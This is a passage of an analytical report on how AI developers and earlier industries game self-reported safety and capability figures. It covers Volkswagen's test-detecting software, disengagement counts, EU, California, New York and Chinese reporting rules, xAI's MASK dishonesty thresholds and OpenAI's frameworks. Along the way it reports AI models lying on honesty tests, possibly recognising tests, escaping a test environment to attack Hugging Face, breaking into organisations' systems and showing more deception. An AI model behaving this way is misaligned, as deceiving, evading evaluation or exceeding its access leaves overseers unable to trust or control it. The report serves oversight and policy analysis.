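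Volkswagen went beyond tuning and installed software in its diesel cars that recognised an emissions test and temporarily switched the car to a cleaner mode. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of breaking the law. The agency said that the software used signals such as steering wheel position to detect a test, and that on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs.

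These two kinds of gaming need different remedies. A more realistic laboratory test, such as the one the EU introduced in 2017, reduces the benefit of legal tuning but doesn't help much against software that can detect the new test too. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy in Volkswagen's cars by measuring their exhaust on ordinary roads, where there was no test for the software to detect.

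*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) lists similar cases. Some smartphones run faster during common speed tests. HP printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges while reviewers were testing the printers, but rejected the cartridges when a software update took effect months later. People wrote this software to mislead, whereas Kovařík and colleagues worry that an AI model might learn to recognise a test by itself.

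### Miles between takeovers in California

California requires companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads to report each year how far the cars drove and how often they disengaged. A disengagement occurs when the technology fails, or when safety requires the human test driver to take over at once. Journalists ranked companies by miles driven per disengagement.

The choice of roads can change a car's miles per disengagement a lot. Suppose a car has one disengagement every 500 miles in a city and one every 10,000 miles on a motorway. If it drives equal distances on each, it averages about 950 miles per disengagement. If the company moves to 90% motorway driving, the same car averages about 3,400.

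The company also decides which takeovers were needed for safety. Google's first report, for the period to November 2015, listed 341 disengagements in about 424,000 miles. Google said its cars left self-driving mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons. It replayed takeovers in a simulator to judge what would have happened if the driver hadn't stepped in. This seems a sensible way to apply the rule, but it made the count depend on Google's own simulator.

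Apple's figures show how much the definition of a disengagement matters. In the year to November 2018, it reported just over one mile per disengagement. From July 2018, it also separately counted "important" disengagements, those that might have led to a safety problem or a traffic violation. These occurred only about once every 2,000 miles.

The Chinese company Baidu went from about 200 miles per disengagement in 2018 to about 18,000 in 2019, which put it ahead of Waymo, the successor to Google's self-driving project. The 2019 figure came from six disengagements in about 108,000 miles. With so few events, reclassifying a handful would have changed the ranking.

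Leading companies themselves objected to the measure. Waymo said that it gave little insight into its cars' abilities, and Kyle Vogt, a founder of its rival Cruise, said it was a myth that the measure showed whether a car was ready for commercial use. The objection is sound, although the companies had an obvious interest in avoiding unflattering comparisons. A company that tests on difficult streets and tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt will look worse than one that does neither. Comparing companies this way could even make testing more dangerous if drivers hesitate to take over.

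The requirement also covers only testing, so the figure leaves out a company's commercial driverless trips. In April 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed rules that would shift reporting from annual disengagements towards more specific events, such as system failures and vehicles that stop and block the road. A stranded car is harder to exclude by definition than a driver's decision to take over, and other people on the road can see it.

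## What AI developers report, and to whom

California requires self-driving firms to report every time a human takes over from the software, but for years no one required developers of general AI models to report anything. These developers chose which test scores to publish, mostly in the documents that accompany a new model, called system cards or model cards. Since 2023, China, the European Union, California and New York have all adopted rules on what the developers must hand over or publish, but the developers still produce almost every figure themselves.

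### Which way each figure is pressed

Some of these figures measure a model's capabilities, and others measure its safety, meaning how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Developers also report incidents, such as a model breaking into another company's computers. The pressure on a figure depends on whether it measures capability or safety.

| Kind of figure | Example | Direction of pressure | What the developer gains |
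|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | Share of programming tasks solved | Up | Customers and investors |
| Dangerous capability | Share of simulated networks broken into | Down | Fewer required safeguards, less outside testing, an earlier release |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Share of requests for weapon instructions refused | Up | Evidence that the safeguards work |
| Refusal of harmless requests | Share of ordinary chemistry questions refused | Down | Fewer annoyed users |
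| Incident counts | Break-ins reported in a year | Down | Less bad publicity, fewer investigations |

Developers sometimes report against these tendencies. In August 2026 OpenAI said that its then-unreleased model Astra had reached a critical safety threshold because it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company paused some of its internal work on the model. A developer that only wanted a low figure would be unlikely to have announced this. But hacking skill is also a selling point, so the pressure on this figure is less one-sided than the table suggests.

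### Full results for the EU, a summary for the public

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model, such as the ones behind chatbots, to keep technical documentation. This includes the model's testing process and evaluation results, according to the text in RGPD's *Article 53*. The provider gives the documentation on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, but the public doesn't get it.

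Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm. They can show that they do so by following a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The main document that a developer must send to the AI Office if it signs the code's safety chapter is a model report. The report contains all test results that bear on the main risks, which include biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over the model, and explains how the developer ran and scored each test.

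The report must include at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. The examples can show whether a model failed a hacking task because it lacked the skill, because it refused to try, or because a tool broke. But five examples won't reliably reveal the cause. If the model refused in 10% of its attempts, there is a 59% chance that none of the five would show a refusal.

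The Code also has a rule on elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability, for example with better tools, better prompts or further training. Developers must try at least as hard as the people who might misuse the model. The rule addresses the pressure to keep dangerous capability figures low, since a half-hearted test is the easiest way to get a low score. The rule is difficult to enforce from a written report, because the AI Office would need to know what a better attempt would have achieved.

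The AI Office normally receives the unredacted model report by the time the model goes on the market, although it can allow a delay of up to 15 business days. Developers publish only a summary, and only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks. They can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. An outsider may therefore learn that a developer considers the risk acceptable without seeing the scores it based that judgement on.

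One provision gives developers a reason to want low scores. A model can count as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one if, among other conditions, it scores no higher on a set of quick benchmarks. The developer then doesn't have to use external evaluators to test the model, publish a summary of the report or provide an update every six months.

Suppose the earlier model solved 40% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark. If the new one solves 40% with basic tools and 48% with good ones, the choice of tools could determine whether an outsider tests it. Samwald and colleagues anticipated some of this. The developer must allow a safety margin for measurement errors, and it can't use the exemption if it has other reasonable grounds to think the new model is riskier. But the developer makes this judgement first, and the AI Office can only review it afterwards.

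Signatories must also report serious incidents. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. These periods start when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, so a slow investigation delays the deadline. English ambulance services had similar discretion over when a response began.

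### The EU's first requests for information

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* reports. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU.

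An article on the legal site Mondaq instead dates the requests to 29 August, which can't be right. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, had already described them in an interview published on 26 August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Borak (2026) reported the same day, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that the EU had sent requests to more than 30 companies. The later date may come from Virkkunen's LinkedIn post that weekend, which Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) quotes.

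Virkkunen later said that safety questions had gone to about ten developers of the most advanced models and copyright questions to about 20 companies. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients. The safety questions covered how developers prevent the theft of their models, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations and how they monitor models after release. These questions are mostly about procedures, which seems a sensible place to start, since a regulator can't interpret a score without knowing how the company produced it.

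The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the provider intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, each request for information must mention these fines, and a company remains responsible for its answer even if its lawyers write it.

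A developer with an embarrassing figure could gain some time by not replying to the AI Office. Mätzler reports that the Office titled its letters "Simple request for information". If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the company for ignoring that one, according to Euractiv. But unlike a reader of system cards, the AI Office knows whom it asked, so silence would draw attention to the company.

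The AI Office can also test a model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* permits this when the provider's information is insufficient, or when the Office wants to investigate a large-scale risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the rules for these tests. The Commission may demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, including to the source code and the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). It may also appoint independent experts and require the developer to switch off any logging that would record the tests.

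Switching off the logs keeps a company from seeing the regulator's questions and preparing its next model for them. A model might still detect a test from the questions alone, much as Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests. The Commission can also reopen a case it closed on the basis of misleading information, so a false figure that is accepted at first may still cause the company trouble later.

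The AI Office may not be able to do such testing often. It has more than 140 staff, of whom over 40 work in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Virkkunen said the models have become so advanced that they are increasingly hard to evaluate. The Office will probably rely on developers' own figures for most models and save its own tests for suspicious cases.

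It is also unclear which incidents the Act covers. In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. The EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the case raises the question of whether the Act applies to models that escape from a test environment. If it doesn't, a developer could leave some of its most worrying incidents out of its reports without breaking any rule.

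### California and New York

California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Kumayama, Levi and colleagues summarise these duties for the law firm Skadden in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*. Each company must publish a safety framework, its own rules for which test results call for which safeguards. The framework must explain how the company assesses whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from causes such as a biological weapon or a cyberattack.

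California's statute, as enacted in September 2025, also requires a transparency report with each new model. In the report, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and describe how far outside evaluators took part. The statute doesn't specify the tests or the pass marks, so two companies can both comply while publishing scores that aren't comparable.

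Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. The public doesn't see these summaries, but they are still useful because a developer may use a model inside the company for months before releasing it, and a system card published at release comes too late to warn anyone about the risks during that period.

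SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe its approach to using third parties to assess risks and check its safeguards, but it doesn't require an audit. The main protection against false figures is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether a large developer follows its own framework. The ban exempts statements that are made in good faith and are reasonable in the circumstances. An invented score would clearly break the ban, but a true score from a weak test is much harder to punish, because the company could argue that its choice of test was reasonable.

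The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the law's main duties, and 0.005% for a company with revenue of $20 billion. Several violations could add up, but for a large developer bad publicity is probably a bigger worry. A company also breaks the law if it fails to follow its published framework, as a complaint about OpenAI's model GPT-5.3-Codex alleges. This gives companies some reason to write vague frameworks, which are harder to violate.

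Companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from public records laws. The office publishes only an annual summary without names, so outsiders can't use it to compare companies or to check whether a company's count is too low.

The definition of an incident is also narrow. Loss of control and unauthorised access to a model's weights count if they cause death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face would probably fall outside both categories. It might fall under another category, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls in a way that increases catastrophic risk, but a company could reasonably dispute that.

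In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to go further and require developers to monitor new models during training and testing for events such as break-ins, although it had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the cost could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but also that such rules might be necessary. More monitoring would make incident counts more informative. At present, a developer that looks carefully for incidents will tend to report more of them and so look worse, as a police force does when it starts to record crimes properly.

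New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing amendments with the legislature that brought it closer to SB 53. In the form she announced, large developers must publish information about their safety rules and report incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The attorney general can sue over missing reports and false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. This office may matter more than the size of the penalties if it has the expertise to question what companies send it. Hochul announced that the law would take effect on 1 January 2027, so it has not yet produced any figures.

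### China's required refusal rates

China comes closest to setting a pass mark. Before launching a generative AI service to the Chinese public, companies must carry out a safety assessment and register with the authorities, at least if the service could influence public opinion. They can do the assessment themselves. The authorities publish lists of registered services, but not their scores. For many firms, being legally barred from launching would be worse than a fine.

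The technical document that Chinese regulators issued for this purpose in February 2024 required a company to write a bank of test questions, draw a random sample and score its service's answers. At least 90% of the ordinary answers had to be acceptable. The service also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Many of the forbidden subjects were political, so a high refusal rate partly measures censorship and is weak evidence of whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

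Setting both refusal rates together is a good idea because it prevents the crudest form of gaming. A company could easily reach 95% on the harmful questions by making its model refuse almost everything, but the model would then fail on the harmless ones.

A company that writes its own questions can also raise its score by including fewer difficult ones. Suppose its model refuses 99% of obviously harmful questions but only 70% of disguised ones. If a fifth of the questions are disguised, the model refuses about 93% overall and fails. If only a tenth are disguised, it refuses about 96% and passes. The company may do this unintentionally, because obvious questions are easier to write.

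A national standard replaced the 2024 document in November 2025. Its requirements are much more detailed, for example on keeping personal information out of training data, according to the introductory note to *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The translators doubt that China can enforce the stricter requirements, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

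Companies can also volunteer for outside testing. CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, invited companies to register their models for safety tests in June and July 2026. It planned to issue certificates and publish the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Results from an outside institute are probably more trustworthy than a company's own, but a company that expects poor results doesn't have to register.

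### How often the figures are missing

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, published a count of how often Chinese developers disclose safety results. According to The Indian Express, the firm examined 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine leading companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. It looked for specific results for a named model, for example on harmful output, privacy or resistance to attempts to bypass its safeguards. A general statement that the company had tested the model for safety didn't count.

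Only 31 releases, or 3.6%, had such a result. For nine of them, or 1.1% of all releases, the company had published the result by launch. The other 22 results came too late for anyone deciding whether to use the model on launch day. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. It also found that no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model together with public tests of dangerous capabilities across cyberattacks, biology and loss of control.

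The count covers only published results. A company may have tested a model privately, and a Chinese regulator may have unpublished refusal rates. The 3.6% figure also weights every release equally. Nine companies can hardly have produced 857 major models in under six years, so many of these were probably minor versions that may not have merited a separate safety test. The share with published results could be quite different among the most capable models.

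The count also does not establish that Chinese developers disclose less than American ones, because SemiAnalysis gave no comparable US figures. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published system cards or safety reports for some of their major launches. That suggests a higher rate, at least for the best-known models, but a fair comparison would also have to count every minor American release.

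The count does show that readers can infer very little about a Chinese model from a missing result. Because 95% of releases have no safety disclosure, a developer that withholds a bad result can easily pass for one that never ran a test, as in Dye's disclosure model.

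## When developers set their own pass marks

Chinese regulators tell companies what share of harmful questions a chatbot must refuse. In the United States and Europe, developers mostly write the equivalent rules themselves, in the safety frameworks that laws such as California's SB 53 require. A developer therefore often picks the test, sets the pass mark, reports its own score, and decides what to do next under its own rules.

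### From a test result to a decision

Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk without stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares the policies of companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, explains that developers use their test results to check whether a model has crossed a threshold. A framework can also set a pass mark for a safety figure, such as the highest rate of dishonest answers at which the company will release a model.

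Suppose a developer's framework requires extra safeguards for any model that solves at least half of a set of hacking tasks, and a new model solves 52%. The developer can add the safeguards. It can also switch to tasks it considers more realistic, of which the model solves 45%. It can raise the threshold to 60%, perhaps because rival models that anyone can download already solve half. Or it can decide that the rule covers only models for the general public, and that this one is for programmers.

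Each of these choices could be sensible, since tests go out of date and nobody can foresee every case when writing a rule. The problem is that the developer chooses after seeing the score. German banks chose their own risk estimates but had to put them into a formula that regulators had written, whereas an AI developer controls the test, the threshold and the interpretation of the rule.

### How xAI measured dishonesty

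xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the Grok models and now also trades as SpaceXAI. In its *Risk Management Framework* of 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also had to have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a public test of 1,000 questions, which xAI used to judge the risk of people losing control of a model.

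MASK scores each question in three steps. The tester first puts the model in a situation where lying would be useful. In one case, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a possible visitor asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The tester then asks the model the same question neutrally in a separate conversation. Finally, the tester compares the two answers. If the model has a consistent belief and contradicts it to the visitor, the answer counts as a lie.

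The dishonesty rate is the share of all questions on which a model lies. Evasive answers don't count as lies, so a model can pass without being honest most of the time. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (AI Lab Watch, 2025) gives the example of Grok 2, an older model that lied on 63% of the questions, answered honestly on 14%, and mostly evaded the rest. If it had evaded another 14% of the questions instead of lying, it would have passed with a dishonesty rate of 49% without giving any more honest answers.

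AI Lab Watch also argues that MASK is the wrong test. It mainly measures whether a model will assert something false when its instructions push it to, which has little to do with whether the model pursues goals of its own. A model with such goals might behave well in tests to gain people's trust. This seems right, so even a score far below the threshold would be weak evidence that people could keep control of the model.

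xAI almost certainly knew that its leading model would pass when it published the threshold. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has the same date as the framework and gives Grok 4, which had been on the market since July, a dishonesty rate of 0.43. An earlier draft of the framework had included example thresholds for capability tests, and Grok 4's hacking scores were well above them. The final version left them out. According to AI Lab Watch, it was never clear what crossing them would have required.

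### One line in the instructions

xAI measured Grok 4's 0.43 with an honesty instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. xAI reports that the instruction lowered the rate, but not what the rate was without it.

xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), published the following month, shows how much such an instruction can matter. It covers a cheaper model that can either reason before it answers or reply at once. xAI released the model without an honesty instruction, but also tested it with one added, which told it to answer truthfully and, if asked to present something incorrect, to remind the user of the truth.

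| Grok 4 Fast | As released | With the added line |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons first | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Replies at once | 0.63 | 0.54 |

The line cut the dishonesty rate by 26 percentage points in one mode and 9 in the other. If Grok 4's instruction had an effect in this range, the model's dishonesty rate without it would have been between 0.52 and 0.69, above the threshold. This is only a rough guess because the line was tested on a different model.

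There is a good case that the instruction was a real safeguard. Volkswagen's cars switched to a cleaner mode only during tests, but people used Grok 4 with the instruction in place, so a test without it would have measured a product that xAI wasn't selling. xAI also noticed that the model's written reasoning sometimes mentioned acting honestly, which suggests that the instruction changed how the model chose its answer.

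This case depends on the instruction staying in place. The framework stated that xAI directly instructs its models not to deceive users, but a month later the company released Grok 4 Fast with no such instruction. The added line also closely fits MASK's questions, many of which pressure the model to present something incorrect, so it may reduce lying more on MASK than in general.

Grok 4 Fast is also evidence that xAI would not do just anything to get a low score. The company could have added one line and reported 0.21, but it put 0.47 and 0.63 in its results table and recommended the line to customers who particularly need truthful answers.

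But 0.63 is over the limit, and xAI released that mode anyway. It had already released a model for programmers that was over the limit, only six days after the framework's date. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) gives that model a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI said the result wasn't a serious concern because it didn't expect many people to use the model as a general assistant. Yet it had run the test because people could use the model for general chat.

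AI Lab Watch pointed out that the framework made no exception for programming models. xAI didn't hide the score, and it may have been right that the release did little harm. But xAI didn't use the pass mark to decide whether to release the model.

### A score of 0.49

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives a dishonesty rate of 0.49 when the model reasons first and 0.46 when it replies at once. Both scores pass, but the first is so close to the threshold that chance matters.

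If a test has n questions and the model lies on a share p of them, the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For Grok 4.1 this is √(0.49 × 0.51/1,000), or about 0.016. The 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or roughly 0.46 to 0.52, which includes the threshold of 0.5. A model with a true rate of 0.51 would score below 0.5 about one time in four. For the other mode, the interval is roughly 0.43 to 0.49, so that mode probably met the standard.

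This calculation treats the 1,000 questions as a random sample of the situations in which a model might lie. That seems the more relevant approach, because the rule was meant to limit how the model behaves in use. If the rule concerned only MASK's own questions, the uncertainty would come from the model answering the same question differently on different runs, and the interval would probably be narrower.

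A developer can allow for chance by leaving a margin. If the whole interval had to lie below 0.5, a model would need to score about 0.47 or less. Grok 4 would pass. Grok 4.1 would pass when it replies at once, but not when it reasons first.

The rise from Grok 4's 0.43 to Grok 4.1's 0.49 is about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, so it probably isn't chance. xAI wrote that training Grok 4.1 to be honest had reduced its lying. That may be true compared with the same model before the training, but Grok 4.1 lied more than Grok 4. A pass mark gives a developer no reason to care about a decline if the model still passes.

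None of this proves gaming. The researchers who found bunching in courts and hospitals had thousands of cases and could estimate how many should have fallen on each side of the line. In these four cards, xAI reported only six scores for its models as released. Four were between 0.43 and 0.49, and the other two were far over the threshold. If xAI set the threshold a little above what Grok 4 already scored, later models would tend to score near it even if nobody adjusted anything.

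### Tests that covered less than they seemed to

Grok 4.1's card also corrected an error in xAI's earlier cards. The Grok 4 card had described a refusal test with thousands of harmful requests in six languages and reported that the model answered almost none of them. In November 2025 xAI disclosed that it had run only the English requests because of a mistake in the settings. On the full set, Grok 4.1 answered 7% of the harmful requests when it reasoned first and 5% when it didn't.

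xAI rightly warned that the new figures aren't comparable with the old ones. The rise could come from the other languages, from a change in the model, or from both. No reader of the earlier cards could have found the mistake, and a company has little reason to recheck a result that looks excellent. Honest mistakes in a developer's favour may therefore survive longer than mistakes against it.

The same card shows how much the other pass mark, answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, depends on interpretation. Grok uses a filter to block such questions before they reach the model. The filter missed 3% of the restricted biology questions, but 20% when the questions included text designed to get past it. The framework didn't specify whether the limit applied to such attacks.

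Even the 20% doesn't prove a breach, because the model may refuse questions that the filter lets through. If it answered fewer than a quarter of those, the overall rate would stay below 5%. xAI didn't report the combined rate, so readers can't tell whether the system met the standard under attack.

### A different test, then no pass mark

On 30 December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, xAI (2025) replaced its framework with a *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* that kept both pass marks. Under SB 53, another release like that of Grok Code Fast 1 could have breached California law as well as xAI's own policy. But the new framework also allowed xAI to revise its list of tests, and noted that the benefits of a release might outweigh the risks identified by a particular test. These provisions make it hard to know what would have counted as a violation.

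The test changed next, as the table shows.

| Model | Date of card | Dishonesty rate | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% | MASK |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | 49% and 46% | MASK |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27% | "Modified version" of MASK |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 0.67% | MASK-Rectified |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 1.90% | MASK-Rectified |

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) places the model's 27% beside Grok 4's 43% and concludes that the new model is significantly more honest. It doesn't explain how xAI modified the test. The figure for Grok 4 is the same as in 2025, so xAI probably didn't retest the old model on the new version. Some of the 16-point improvement may therefore come from the test.

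Grok 4.20 also has a mode in which several copies of the model work together. xAI gave no dishonesty rate for it, because MASK has to replace the system prompt, which interferes with the instructions to each copy. That's a reasonable technical explanation, but customers still got a product that nobody had checked against the pass mark.

Some results without a pass mark got much worse. In a test of hijacking the model while it uses tools, attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Grok 4 and 33% of the time against Grok 4.20. xAI suggested that the new model lied less because it followed instructions better. It also reported that better obedience to system prompts made the model more willing to follow those that encourage misuse. In the test with such prompts, the violation rate rose from 16% to 32%.

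If xAI is right about the cause, the same trait improved a score that had a pass mark and worsened one that didn't. That resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem of measured and unmeasured tasks. But xAI may have wanted a more obedient model for ordinary commercial reasons, and it published the bad results along with the good one.

xAI dropped its threshold on 30 June 2026, when it adopted a framework that refers to thresholds and risk tiers but contains no numerical pass mark, for MASK or anything else (xAI, 2026). The final decision reflects an "overall judgment based on all the available evidence". xAI may have wanted a rule that it couldn't easily break, now that breaking one could be illegal. But it may also have been adapting to the EU's code of practice, whose terms the new framework borrows, shortly before the EU began to enforce its rules.

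Dropping the number is partly defensible. If MASK reveals little about loss of control, a broader judgement could lead to better decisions than a limit of one in two. But outsiders could compare 71.9% with one in two and see that xAI had missed its own standard, and they can't check an overall judgement in the same way.

Two weeks later, xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) reported a dishonesty rate of 0.67%, which it called a "release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". The new version of the test, MASK-Rectified, no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously and knowingly role-playing.

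There's a fair argument for this change, since a model that plays along with an absurd scenario may not be trying to deceive anyone. A reader of the AI Lab Watch post had already objected that current models recognize they aren't marketing assistants at a zoo.

Yet companies do use AI models as sales and marketing assistants, and their instructions can look much like the ones in the test. A customer who buys a ticket to see a mammoth is misled whether or not the model treats its answer as part of a role. Since MASK often creates the pressure to lie by giving the model a role, the new exemption could also exclude most of the lies from the score. xAI could have shown how many it excluded by also publishing Grok 4.5's score under the old grading. Without that score, readers can't tell how much of the fall from 27% came from the model being more honest.

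The questions may have changed too. A rate of 0.67% would mean 6.7 lies out of 1,000 questions, so xAI either used a different number of questions or averaged several runs.

xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) first appeared on 12 August 2026. A revision five days later lists MASK among the results that xAI had corrected, and gives a rate of 1.90%. It doesn't include the earlier figure, so a reader who has only the revised card can't tell how large the error was or whom it favoured. The card also states that the model scored below the June framework's safety thresholds for biology and chemistry, but the framework has no numbers to compare the scores with.

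Some errors in these cards make the company's model look worse. The first version of the Grok 4.5 card gave the model 85.3% on a test of answering questions by searching the web. After a revision on 20 July, xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) gave it 38.4%, and the August card returned to 85.3%. The revised card also gives the model 38.4% on an unrelated database test, and a competitor's scores on the two tests are identical too, so someone probably copied the wrong rows. At least some of the changes in xAI's figures are therefore likely due to carelessness.

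### An ambiguous rule at OpenAI

OpenAI's framework has also led to a dispute, but over what the rule means. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as "High" in cybersecurity, a level that brings extra safeguards. OpenAI hadn't established that the model was that capable but couldn't rule it out. This cautious choice went against the usual pressure to keep figures for dangerous capabilities low.

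The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then complained that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without some of the safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model rated High in cybersecurity. The missing safeguards were meant to stop the model from acting against its developer's wishes, for instance by deceiving people or sabotaging research. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that is High in cybersecurity and can also work on its own over long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do.

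Both sides accept the High rating but disagree about whether it is enough to trigger the safeguards or whether a second condition must also hold, so a better hacking test wouldn't settle the dispute. OpenAI's reading is plausible on safety grounds, since a model that loses track of long tasks would find it harder to carry out a plan against its developer. But OpenAI wrote the rule, and it explained the narrower reading when it had a model that would have needed the safeguards under the broader one.

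Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract term against whoever drafted it. A regulator could similarly apply the stricter reading of an ambiguous safety framework until the developer publishes a clarification. That would reward clear drafting, but it might also lead developers to remove specific commitments, as xAI did in June 2026.

California's attorney general doesn't appear to have announced a decision on the complaint. Until there is one, other developers can't be sure how freely they may interpret their own rules.

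### A release that OpenAI stopped

A developer's own standards can stop a release. OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it, Reuters reported that September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model did not meet the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

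OpenAI gave up a planned release in a very competitive market, although it could have looked for an easier test or interpreted its standards more narrowly. That decision is better evidence than any published pass mark, and it counts against the assumption that developers always find a way to pass.

The case is less informative about failures that wouldn't bother customers. A model that deceives its users and oversteps its instructions is a worse product as well as a more dangerous one, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold it back. OpenAI might have released the model if it had missed the standard by only a percentage point, or if the problem had been a skill that customers wanted, such as finding flaws in software.

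## How test set-up, selection and model behaviour move AI figures

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its test results. But the same model can produce very different results depending on which tools it has, how many attempts count and how the test scores answers. A developer can also test several versions and report only the best one. Sometimes the model's behaviour changes the figure, because it acts differently when it detects a test or reaches the answer in a way the rules forbid.

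### One attempt or eight

Suppose a model has a 15% chance of completing a hacking task each time it tries. With one attempt per task, it scores about 15%. If the tester allows eight attempts and counts a task as solved when any of them works, the chance that all eight fail is 0.85⁸, or about 27%, so the score rises to about 73%. A framework that requires extra safeguards at 50% would require them with eight attempts but not with one.

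This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and the tasks equally hard. If the model always solved 15 tasks out of 100 and never solved the others, it would score 15% whether it had one attempt or eight. Readers therefore can't work out one figure from the other, and a developer would have to publish both.

The right number of attempts to allow in a test depends on the danger being tested. Someone breaking into networks can often try again after a failure, and knows when an attempt has worked. But a person seeking help with a biological weapon may be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one, and checking each answer could take weeks.

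Attempts are only one part of elicitation. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Zach Stein-Perlman (2025) lists some more mundane problems. The tester may leave out an important tool, or the model may give up too early or put a correct answer in the wrong format. People who use the model in earnest can fix all of these. A developer has less reason to fix them in a test of dangerous skills, so they can remain even if no one intends to mislead.

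Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound. An honest success shows that the model has the skill, while a failure may only mean that the tester didn't find the right set-up. This is a problem for safety frameworks, because a developer that wants to release a model without extra safeguards needs the upper bound. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that developers should state and justify the assumptions behind their tests, including the assumption that they tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities.

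### Gaps between testers in 2025

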